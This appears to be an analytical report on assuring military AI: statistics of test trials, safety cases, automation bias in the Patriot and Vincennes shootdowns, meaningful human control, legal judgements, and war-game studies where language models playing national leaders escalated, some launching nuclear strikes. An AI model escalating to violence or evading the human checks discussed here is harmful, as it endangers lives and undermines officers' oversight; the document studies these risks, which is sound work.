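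Since 2021, researchers have also moved from testing the model to testing the system around it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines robustness as the whole AI-enabled system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or conditions change. It counts logs and monitoring data as evidence alongside test scores. In December 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft standard for comment on statistical methods for assessing neural networks.

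### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose the buyer wants fewer than one serious failure in 1,000 uses. If the component fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 0.001, testers need enough trials that a component with *p* = 0.001 would get through them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

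0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,740. In general, *n* trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A planning tool that gives sound advice 20 times out of 20 in an exercise could still fail one time in eight.

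Testers can collect 3,000 labelled images without much difficulty, but getting 3,000 independent ones is hard. If the images come from ten satellite passes of 300 each, haze during one pass can spoil all 300 images from it. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per pass and ρ is the correlation between failures within a pass. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 images provide as much information as about 97 independent ones, and the testers can only rule out failure rates above roughly 3 per cent. For a tool that drafts courses of action, one trial is a whole planning cycle, so 3,000 trials at one a day would take more than eight years.

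The trials also have to resemble war, but realistic trials are seldom possible in advance. Launchers that stand in rows at known bases in peacetime will be hidden in wartime. After a strike, the attacker may never learn what the vehicle was, so nobody can check whether the detector identified it correctly. A simulator can generate 3,000 battles overnight, but the resulting bound applies to simulated battles and may not hold for real ones.

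A correct bound on the failure rate can stop holding when conditions change. Suppose the detector never fails on bare ground but fails on 2 per cent of snow scenes, and 60 of the 3,000 test scenes contain snow. There is a 30 per cent chance (0.98⁶⁰) that the test shows no failures. The bound would be correct for this mix of scenes, because the overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.4 in 1,000. If 60 per cent of scenes contain snow in January, the rate rises to 12 in 1,000 without any change to the detector. The buyer can demand a separate bound for snow, but that takes another 3,000 trials in those conditions.

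### Scoring text

Testers can check a detector's boxes against an answer key, but they cannot check a summary that way. Automatic scores that count the words a summary shares with a reference summary are a poor substitute. If the reference is "The brigade has moved to the border without its ammunition," a summary that replaces "without" with "with" matches nine of the ten words but reverses the meaning. "Ammunition stayed behind when the brigade went to the border" is correct but matches only six.

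A better method is to break each summary into factual claims and have experts check each one against the sources. The experts should also list any facts a commander needed that the summary left out, since otherwise a short, vague summary can score perfectly. This method is slow, and experts disagree about which omissions matter. Testers can use a second language model to do the marking, which is fast, but it may miss the first model's errors, just as a model checking its own work may.

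Testers also have to repeat each question, because answers vary from run to run. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which this variation persisted even under settings that users expected to remove it, and in which averages over a whole dataset hid it. Suppose testers ask 100 questions ten times each, and 90 per cent of the answers are right. The model may be right every time on 90 questions and wrong every time on the other ten, in which case staff can learn which subjects to avoid. Or it may get every question wrong one time in ten, in which case staff can't prevent errors by avoiding particular subjects.

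Scoring is even harder when the system is an agent, meaning a language model that also chooses sources, calls other software and carries out a task in many steps. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two unit moves. The first transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The second removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Standard test design sorts cases into classes and samples from each, and both moves would fall under "unit reassignment". A tester who sampled only the first would pass the system without examining the second.

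### Choosing the measure afterwards

A team that chooses which test or measure to report after seeing the results can make a mediocre component look good without falsifying anything. Suppose a detector's true accuracy is 82 per cent, the contract requires 85, and the test uses 200 images. The detector has about a 16 per cent chance of reaching 85 by luck. If the team runs ten such tests on different sets of images and reports the best, that chance rises to about 82 per cent. A team testing a component that produces text has even more freedom, because it can report whichever of completeness, fluency, factual errors, time saved or graders' preference came out best.

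Janssens and Middeldorp describe a hypothetical case, involving a hailstorm, in which a manufacturer's employee deliberately adjusts the data until the accuracy passes 85 per cent. They call this probability hacking. In a second hypothetical case, a start-up trains its drone detector only on fixed-wing drones and, without cheating, wins a tender on its test results. The system then fails to detect an attacking rotary-wing drone. They propose that developers register their research design, including the data, in advance and record any later changes, so that the buyer can compare what they planned with what they reported.

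Registration would make selective reporting much easier to catch, and the buyer would have known about the fixed-wing data. But it wouldn't stop a developer from registering a plan to test only in good weather and then following it. The paper's claim that probability hacking is very hard or even impossible to discover afterwards also seems too strong. If an independent team tests the component on images the manufacturer has never seen, an inflated score should drop, even if the team can't tell why. Buyers need both registration and independent testing, and the independent test set has to stay hidden from the manufacturer.

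### From test scores to approval

After the technical tests, analysts try the detector. In a simple trial, half of them search a set of images with it and half without it, then the groups switch and search a second set. Testers record the number of launchers found, the number of false reports and the time taken. Unlike accuracy figures alone, such a trial can show whether analysts do better with the tool than without it. It shows less about how analysts perform when they are tired, rushed and no longer aware of being watched.

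The developers then assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use case. They start from a hazard, such as staff listing a school bus as a launcher. They may then argue that the detector wrongly marks ten civilian vehicles a day and that analysts reject 95 per cent of these, so one gets through every two days. A further check against radar should stop most of those. Writing the argument out makes it easier to challenge. The 95 per cent may come from a trial with easy images, and a bus that looks like a launcher to the detector may well look like one to the analyst. A well-written safety case can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) points developers to AMLAS, a University of York method that provides patterns for building safety cases for machine learning.

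Security accreditation is a parallel process that covers the network and its data, as it did for MSS NATO. Smith and colleagues assume that such an assessment is done separately, and they add attacks specific to machine learning, such as an intruder replacing the saved model file with another.

Approval is a separate decision from these steps. Richard and colleagues write that an authority, usually outside the test organisation, weighs the test findings against operational need, cost and schedule. It may field a component that tested poorly because the alternative is worse, which can be reasonable if the component's users know about the poor results.

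### After approval

Once the detector is in use, the easiest way to monitor it is to track the share of its marks that analysts reject. If that share climbs from 20 to 35 per cent in a week, something has changed in the images, the detector or the analysts. The share does not measure how many launchers the detector missed, so someone also has to search a random sample of unmarked images.

Earlier test results may no longer hold after a model is updated. Suppose a retrained detector finds 920 of the 1,000 test launchers instead of 900. It may have gained 60 and lost 40 that the old version found, and analysts who knew the old version's weak spots now have to learn new ones. Strictly, the claim based on 3,000 clean trials applies only to the old model. Testers can run the same images again, but if developers see the results every time, they will gradually fit the model to that set. A more cautious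 team keeps some test images hidden from developers and compares the two versions on live data for a while before showing analysts the new version's detections. Engineers who retrain overnight, as Maven's did in 2022, have no time for this.

An agent's behavior can change without a software update. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a maritime picture across shifts and stores its own inferences with the sensor reports, and the relieving officer cannot tell the two apart. The stored material affects what the agent does next, but no rule triggers a retest because the software version is the same. They propose that test evidence should state the conditions under which it expires, and that a named person should be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

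They derived these problems from how agents work and from 240 publicly documented test practices, mostly American, British and NATO ones. They ran no tests, and classified programmes may already handle some of these problems. They also excluded classifiers and language models that answer single questions without retained context, so their conclusion that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about a system's behaviour applies only to agents. Armed forces are now preparing to bring agents into headquarters. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

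### Who can refuse

Of the texts compared here, JSP 936 applies most directly to a British project team. It explicitly covers course-of-action tools and command-and-control applications, and uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. When the ministry buys a civilian robot for military use, the team *must* identify how military conditions differ from civilian ones and test the AI for any drop in performance. For digital systems, which include most headquarters software, the corresponding passage says only that the team *should* identify the operating conditions and, where the AI advises an operator, other sources of information. According to *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the directive also calls for continuous performance monitoring and for including AI risks in the wider safety case.

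The ministry's cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot comply must assess the risk and plan how they will reach compliance. The companion toolkit for ethical risk assessment is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a military-ethics project, so outsiders cannot check how teams apply it. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major part of the ministry now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. The risk owner, who works for the same ministry that wants the system, judges whether the evidence is adequate. In aviation, developers must also submit a certification item on their machine learning to the Military Aviation Authority for its agreement, but this requirement does not cover a planning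 tool in an army headquarters.

NATO has less power over its members than the British ministry has over its staff. In 2021 it adopted six Principles of Responsible Use, which it describes as a baseline for Allies, and it then set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board with one nominee from each member state. In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). It is unclear whether the board issued the standard. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO still wrote of developing a "baseline recommendation" on testing and certification.

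NATO's founding text for the board describes the standard as a process standard, so a certificate would show that a team had followed certain steps, not that its detector had reached a certain accuracy. NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard "once issued", but member states may choose whether to use it. Until then, the people in charge of a NATO project periodically assess themselves against the principles. The Sandia method uses an independent team to avoid this kind of self-assessment. The board's listed functions are to produce toolkits, guide NATO bodies and share good practice, and do not include refusing a system.

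The revised strategy also promises "key elements" of an alliance-wide testing landscape, built on test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. Shared centres could help small member states that cannot afford their own laboratories. The strategy describes what the centres need to be able to do, but it does not require member states to send systems to them or give the centres the power to block a system.

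The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a non-binding paper that experts from industry, universities and defence ministries wrote as "food for thought" for EU governments. Its recommendations include a shift towards assurance while a system is running, a way to manage incremental changes, and a standard evaluation framework for general-purpose AI in defence. These are sensible because they address the areas where a one-off test before delivery works worst.

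The United States has a statutory check, but it was designed for weapons. The law requires operational testing before a major weapons programme goes into full production, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports the results to Congress. The director can embarrass a programme but does not decide whether to field it. In a memorandum of May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. In his AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, he set a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Completing 3,000 trials in 30 days would mean running 100 a day. With labelled satellite images, the trials would take an afternoon of computing, but a planning tool would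 need 100 staffs working in parallel for a month.

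## Can officers judge a machine's advice well enough to control it?

Safety cases for decision-support systems often rely on a person to catch the errors that testing missed. In the earlier example, analysts rejected 95 per cent of a detector's ten false marks a day. If they rejected only half, five a day would get through instead of one every two days. The analysts' error rate therefore matters as much as the detector's, but researchers know much less about it.

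People can misjudge a machine's advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) also divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

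### Approval without control

An officer who must approve every recommendation may still have little influence on the result. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations a day, 20 of them wrong, and a proper check takes 12 minutes. One officer can check 40 in an eight-hour shift. If the officer picks them at random and a check reveals three errors in four, then

share of errors caught = share checked × chance that a check finds the error = 0.2 × 0.75 = 15 per cent.

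The officer catches three of the 20 errors but just clicks through the other 160 recommendations, and the log records all of them as approved by a human. The headquarters can do better by adding officers or by checking the most dangerous recommendations first. Checking those with the lowest machine scores helps less, because officers would never check a combine harvester that the model labels "launcher" with a score of 0.97.

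More time doesn't help an officer who has no independent information. If a summary leaves out the word "without", an officer could study it for an hour and not notice. To catch the error, they would need the original report or a source that the software did not use. Officers also can't control what the software omits by approving or rejecting only the courses of action it proposes.

Other people shape the advice before it reaches the officer. *Integrators at war*, by Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), examines the people who mediate between AI systems and decisions to use force. For example, a technician who raises a detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes some real launchers from the map, and the commander may never hear of the change. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, calls this sharing of choices between humans and machines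 "distributed agency".

Analysts' skills can also fade. An analyst who learned the job by approving the software's detections may miss an error that one who learned by searching thousands of images might recognise at once. This loss would be hard to notice while the software works. A headquarters could track it by having analysts regularly search images without the tool and comparing their scores from year to year. The loss would matter a great deal if 20 operators do replace 2,000 specialists, as the *Times* reported of MSS NATO, because the 20 could not take over the work by hand if the software failed.

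### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Tsamados and Taddeo (2024) point out that the debate about human control of military AI grew partly out of research on automation in air defence. The best-known case involves Patriot, an American missile system that classified aircraft with hand-written rules, not machine learning. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

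Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures. An error in an automated decision aid started the chain, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the error more likely to lead to a launch. The automated tracking and the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones both contributed.

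The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on identifying false alarms, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic. Even a more sceptical crew might well have fired, because holding fire would have meant risking their lives with almost no other information to set against the display. "Automation bias" therefore only partly describes the case, since the term implies that the crew had better information available.

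Kahn and colleagues use another shootdown to illustrate algorithm aversion. In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a weaker claim, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending and took it for an Iranian fighter. In both accounts, the system's data were more accurate than the crew's judgement. Training crews only to distrust their machines might have helped in 2003, but it would have made the 1988 error more likely.

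### Measuring automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a national-security task. They surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including Russia, China and four current NATO members (the United States, Britain, France and Sweden). Participants used a guide to identifying features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw a partly obscured aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds.

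Participants gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received a recommendation they could follow or ignore. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether it was right. In a control condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

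People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least, peaked at 25 per cent for those with some, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

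The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. It includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than chance, so following a system with "extensive testing" may have been sensible. The drop at the upper end is based on few people, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1.

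Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
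| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice (share of all easy AI rounds) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a predicted share of rounds with wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice (share of all easy AI rounds) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

By either measure, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as the public. The real gap may be larger, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. If participants' first answers were right as often as they had been during practice, wrong advice overturned about 11 per cent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 per cent of the public's.

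The last row of the table needs more caution because its count of rejected correct advice appears to include many rounds in which the cadet was already right and the machine agreed. By design, the advice was correct in only about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, so their 229 "rejections" would mean that they kept their first answer in nearly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but such a count doesn't measure how often people reject help they need.

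The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 against 11.4). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. In a headquarters, a phrase such as "full technical operational capability" could likewise increase officers' trust without providing evidence about the task in front of them.

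### From cadets to a headquarters

The difference between cadets and the public remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. They suggest military education may explain it but acknowledge they cannot prove this. AI background had no significant effect of its own in their model, which counts somewhat against the idea that knowing more about AI made the cadets more careful. The cadets all attended one American academy and answered three years after the public sample, which came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap matters little because identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail requires no knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for the task, but many people's expectations of AI changed between 2022 and 2025.

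The evidence on serving personnel is thinner. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko in the US military and his earlier work with Robert Sparrow on cadets. By their summary, military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of its proper use and oversight. Lushenko used a conjoint design, in which people judge hypothetical cases whose features vary. Such answers show what officers prefer, but officers may behave differently when they are tired and have a queue of recommendations to review. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned, mid-career and senior officers.

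The findings that people make both errors, and that groups differ in how often they make them, probably generalize better from the public and cadet samples than the percentages do. Participants faced no danger, worked alone for a few minutes and had no commander waiting for an answer. They also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an analyst using a detector usually sees an image with the boxes already on it. An analyst who never forms an independent view may be easier to mislead, so the experiments could understate the problem. The experiments also measured only errors of commission, not errors of omission such as overlooking a launcher that the detector failed to box.

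Conversational systems resemble the experiment even less. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for a NATO symposium, Chiou and Lee argue that interactive AI does not fit easily into the older research model, in which a person supervises a high-performing machine on a well-defined task. An officer can accept or reject the word "enemy", but a three-page plan may have a good route, a wrong fuel estimate and an unstated assumption about the weather, and the officer has to find out which parts to reject.

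A more accurate machine does not necessarily solve the problem. People make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera cited by Kahn and colleagues. Suppose a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time and its users catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 1 per cent of its outputs are undetected errors. If a new version is wrong only 1 per cent of the time but its users relax and catch only 20 per cent of the errors, 0.8 per cent of its outputs would still be undetected errors. The staff would do much less checking, but the system would be only slightly safer.

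### NATO's research on meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is control by people who understand the situation and the system well enough, and have enough time, to change the outcome. NATO's scientists have worked on the idea through a workshop (HFM-322, 2023), a research group (HFM-330) and a symposium (HFM-377). HFM is the Human Factors and Medicine panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization. The research group's report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

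The report classifies control by when people exercise it, who exercises it and what they exercise it over. Control can be prior, as when a commander bans the use of a launcher detector in towns before an operation, or in real time, as when an analyst rejects one of the detector's marks. For the officer with 200 recommendations a day, prior control can achieve much more, because one ban removes a whole class of errors. Control can also rest with one person or be distributed among several, such as the technician who sets the threshold, the analyst and the commander. Distributing control brings in more knowledge, but each person may assume that another has checked. Finally, an officer can control a plan directly by rewriting it, or indirectly by changing the objectives set for the planning software.

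The group's "bowtie" model extends this beyond the person at the screen. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) link the system of one human and one machine to ever larger ones: systems of systems, organisations, societies and the global environment. The model is meant to help people consider both the local and the wider view when they design or evaluate a system. Suppose an analyst approves a false mark on a school bus. The screen may have hidden the age of the image, the organisation may have required 60 approvals an hour, and a government may have cut the analysts' training to save money. An inquiry that looked only at the analyst would miss causes that could lead the next analyst to make the same error.

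The report also sets out 17 methods for achieving control. They range from design guidelines to training and measures of situation awareness, according to Nordic Defence Sector's summary of NATO's press release. Researchers in the same field, several from the Dutch research organisation TNO, have developed related methods in separate papers. Five of these approaches would work roughly as follows when applied to headquarters software.

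- **Design guidelines** tell engineers what a screen must show. For a detector, this could be the time of each photograph, a link to the original image and a button that removes the boxes.
- **Situation-awareness measures** test whether people know what is going on. Testers typically pause an exercise, blank the screens and ask questions such as where the nearest enemy battalion is and how old that report is. An officer who can only repeat the software's recommendation would do badly.
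- **Training** can include deliberate machine failures, so that officers see what a false detection or an invented sentence looks like before they meet one in a crisis.
- **Team design patterns** are reusable descriptions of how people and machines share a task. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) draws on cognitive engineering, the study of how people think and work with technical systems. In one possible pattern, the software ranks targets and an officer approves the list. In another, the officer makes a list before seeing the software's, which takes longer but preserves an independent view.
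- **A socio-technical feedback loop** uses incidents to correct the system at the level where the problem arose. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop* (2024) illustrates this with a guard who can order remotely operated guns to fire on identified hostile vehicles inside a defence zone. The fault might be a broken actuator, a poor division of responsibilities in the team, or discrimination against a group of people, and each needs a different repair.

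The British paper *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* builds on the group's four years of work and adds that the right kind of human involvement depends on the system and its use. A supply forecast, for example, doesn't need the same checks as a target list.

Some of these approaches have been tested more than others. Researchers have measured situation awareness in pilots and air-traffic controllers for decades, though a good score does not guarantee a good decision. The West Point results support training indirectly but did not isolate its effect. The gun scenario is a deliberately small, simplified illustration of the feedback loop, so it can't show that the method reduces errors. The NATO-published summary of the HFM-377 symposium warns against letting human factors become "the first victim of speed (again)" and still calls for "robust evaluation metrics"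 for meaningful human control.

### Is the concept too vague to test?

Critics object that "meaningful" can cover almost anything. A ministry could declare that its officers have meaningful control because they press a button, and no test could prove it wrong. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control*, which favours the concept, acknowledges that it remains unclear how to turn it into concrete, verifiable requirements. Nordic Defence Sector reports broad agreement that such control is necessary but different views of what it means in practice.

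Supporters reply that vague concepts can be broken down into measurable conditions. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* attempted this in 2022, and Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, offers principles meant to apply to autonomous systems in any field. Each field still needs its own numbers, which are slow to find. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* used a focus group of five experts to explore how to measure control while humans and robots reassign tasks between them. Any measures a focus group proposes must then be tested on working teams.

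A headquarters could test how well its staff judges a system's advice by planting known errors among the recommendations during an exercise and counting what the staff rejects. Suppose three staffs each receive 500 recommendations, 50 of them wrong.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Staff A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| Staff B | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0 of 450 (0%) |
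| Staff C | 40 of 50 (80%) | 360 of 450 (80%) |

Only Staff A can tell good advice from bad. Staff B approves everything, and Staff C catches as many errors as Staff A only because it rejects four-fifths of all advice, whether good or bad. Testers could therefore require a staff to reject at least 80 per cent of planted errors and no more than 10 per cent of good advice, at the pace expected in war. They could also require officers to be able to stop an action within a set time after spotting an error.

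This largely answers the objection that the concept cannot be tested, although someone still has to choose the thresholds. With only 50 planted errors, though, a result of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 67 to 89 per cent. Staffs that expect planted errors will look harder than usual, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The result also applies only to the staff and software version tested. A January 2026 toolkit from the AutoPractices project makes recommendations for protecting human agency at nine stages, from before a system's development to its retirement, and this kind of test would need repeating at several of them.

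### Judgements the law asks of people

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to make judgements that a machine's score can distort. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most NATO members but not the United States, though the US accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under the Protocol, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

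The Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about their status, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. If software lists people as fighters only when they score above 0.9, whoever chose that cutoff has in effect answered part of the legal question, perhaps without knowing it. A commander who reads a score of 0.9 as a 90 per cent probability that someone is a fighter may also badly misjudge the doubt, as in the launcher example.

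Estimates of civilian harm can also mislead by hiding uncertainty. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a building is empty and a 20 per cent chance that 15 people are sheltering in it. The average is three deaths. If the screen shows only "3", the commander may weigh the value of the target against a small, certain loss, unaware that there is a one in five chance of killing 15 people. Another hour of drone surveillance might rule that out, and the law may require this precaution, but a commander who sees only the average may not think to order it.

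Software can also limit which targets an officer considers. When several objectives offer a similar military advantage, the Protocol requires the attacker to choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. If the software shows an officer five targets and ranks a sixth too low to display, the officer will not compare it with the others, even if attacking it would endanger civilians less. The Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, reported that participants at an expert session on decision support and international law discussed how such systems can erode human control and change the role of human decision-making. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed limits on decision support partly because of the same concern.

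Machine advice can also improve legal judgements. Software can search a list of protected sites in seconds and warn a tired officer about a clinic beside the target. Kahn and colleagues add that critics often blame the technology for human error, except where an organisation's own procedures tell people to follow the software without thinking. The Patriot case supports their point about procedures, since the practice of defaulting to automated settings came from the organisation. A staff could instead require the officer and the legal adviser to write down their own view of the target and the expected harm before they see the software's. That is feasible for a strike planned over two days, but a crew with one minute to decide would have no time for it.

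## What have experiments shown when AI plans or advises in simulated war?

Researchers use war games to study what a language model would advise in a crisis. Players in these games make the decisions of a government or a commander in an invented conflict. Some experiments test judgement by having a model play a national leader and recording how far it escalates, meaning how far it raises the level of violence. Others test staff work by checking whether software can draft usable courses of action. No person in the crisis games below received a model's advice and then made the decision, so applying the results to a headquarters requires further argument.

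### Eight countries and fourteen days

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight fictional countries. In each game, all eight ran on the same model: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 or GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Each game lasted 14 one-day turns. On every turn, the model wrote out its reasoning for each country and then picked up to three actions, plus messages, from a list of 27 that ran from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team ran ten games per model from each of three starting points (no incident, an invasion and a cyberattack), 150 in all.

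The researchers scored each action for escalation: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. They added up each country's scores for each turn and averaged the totals across the eight countries. With GPT-3.5 and no initial incident, this average rose from 10.15 to 26.02 over a game. The paper calls this a rise of 256 per cent, but 26.02 is 2.56 times the starting value, so the rise is 156 per cent. No model significantly de-escalated over a game, and all of them built up their armed forces. In some games with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single turn.

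| Model (no initial incident) | Average score | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 4.4 | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.65% | 7.08% |

The average score is a poor guide to danger. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama 2, even though GPT-4 took no violent actions and Llama 2 occasionally launched nuclear weapons. GPT-4's total was higher largely because it took about three times as many actions per game. A commander would probably worry more about the last column, where even 0.21 per cent amounts to 1.2 nuclear attacks per game.

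Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and warn that the details of their prompts probably affected the results. Even the game without an incident was not entirely neutral, because the descriptions of some countries included a wish to change the world order. No people played the game, so the study can't show whether humans would have escalated less than the models. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so their rates are out of date.

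### Experts in the same crisis

A second study from 2024, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues), did include people. It sorted 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. Each team made two moves and chose from 21 possible actions. In the first move, the team set the rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, it planned a response after the weapon had misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with each model simulating whole teams of six. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each configuration.

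GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, with no statistically significant difference. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models did not come closer to the experts. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the new weapon more for automated targeting.

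This study's results are more mixed than the summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which says it found the models significantly more aggressive than people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave more aggressive answers, closer to those of the experts, when they first wrote out a discussion among the players than when they were asked directly for the team's decision. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as the discussion grew longer. An officer who asks a model to "think it through as a team" may therefore get a more violent recommendation than one who asks only for the answer.

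Orders also changed the results. The experts' briefing contained three priorities from the president: protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and, last, avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its prompt included these priorities than when it didn't. The only change in GPT-4 and GPT-4o was that they became less likely to choose some of the options for holding fire. By the second move, the priorities made no significant difference.

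Descriptions of the players, by contrast, had no significant effect on the choices, even when the researchers described whole teams as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. This counts against using such models to play the adversary in an exercise, since a staff would want a cautious opponent and a reckless one to behave differently. The simulated players also hardly ever disagreed, even when the prompt told them to. Lamparth and colleagues expect better models to improve the discussions but doubt that further training would make a model's strategic preferences predictable.

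### The same question, twenty answers

In both of these games, the models picked from a fixed list, but a staff officer would usually ask an open question and get a paragraph back. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models what the president should do in the Taiwan Strait scenario. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared all 190 pairs, and repeated this 20 times for each model.

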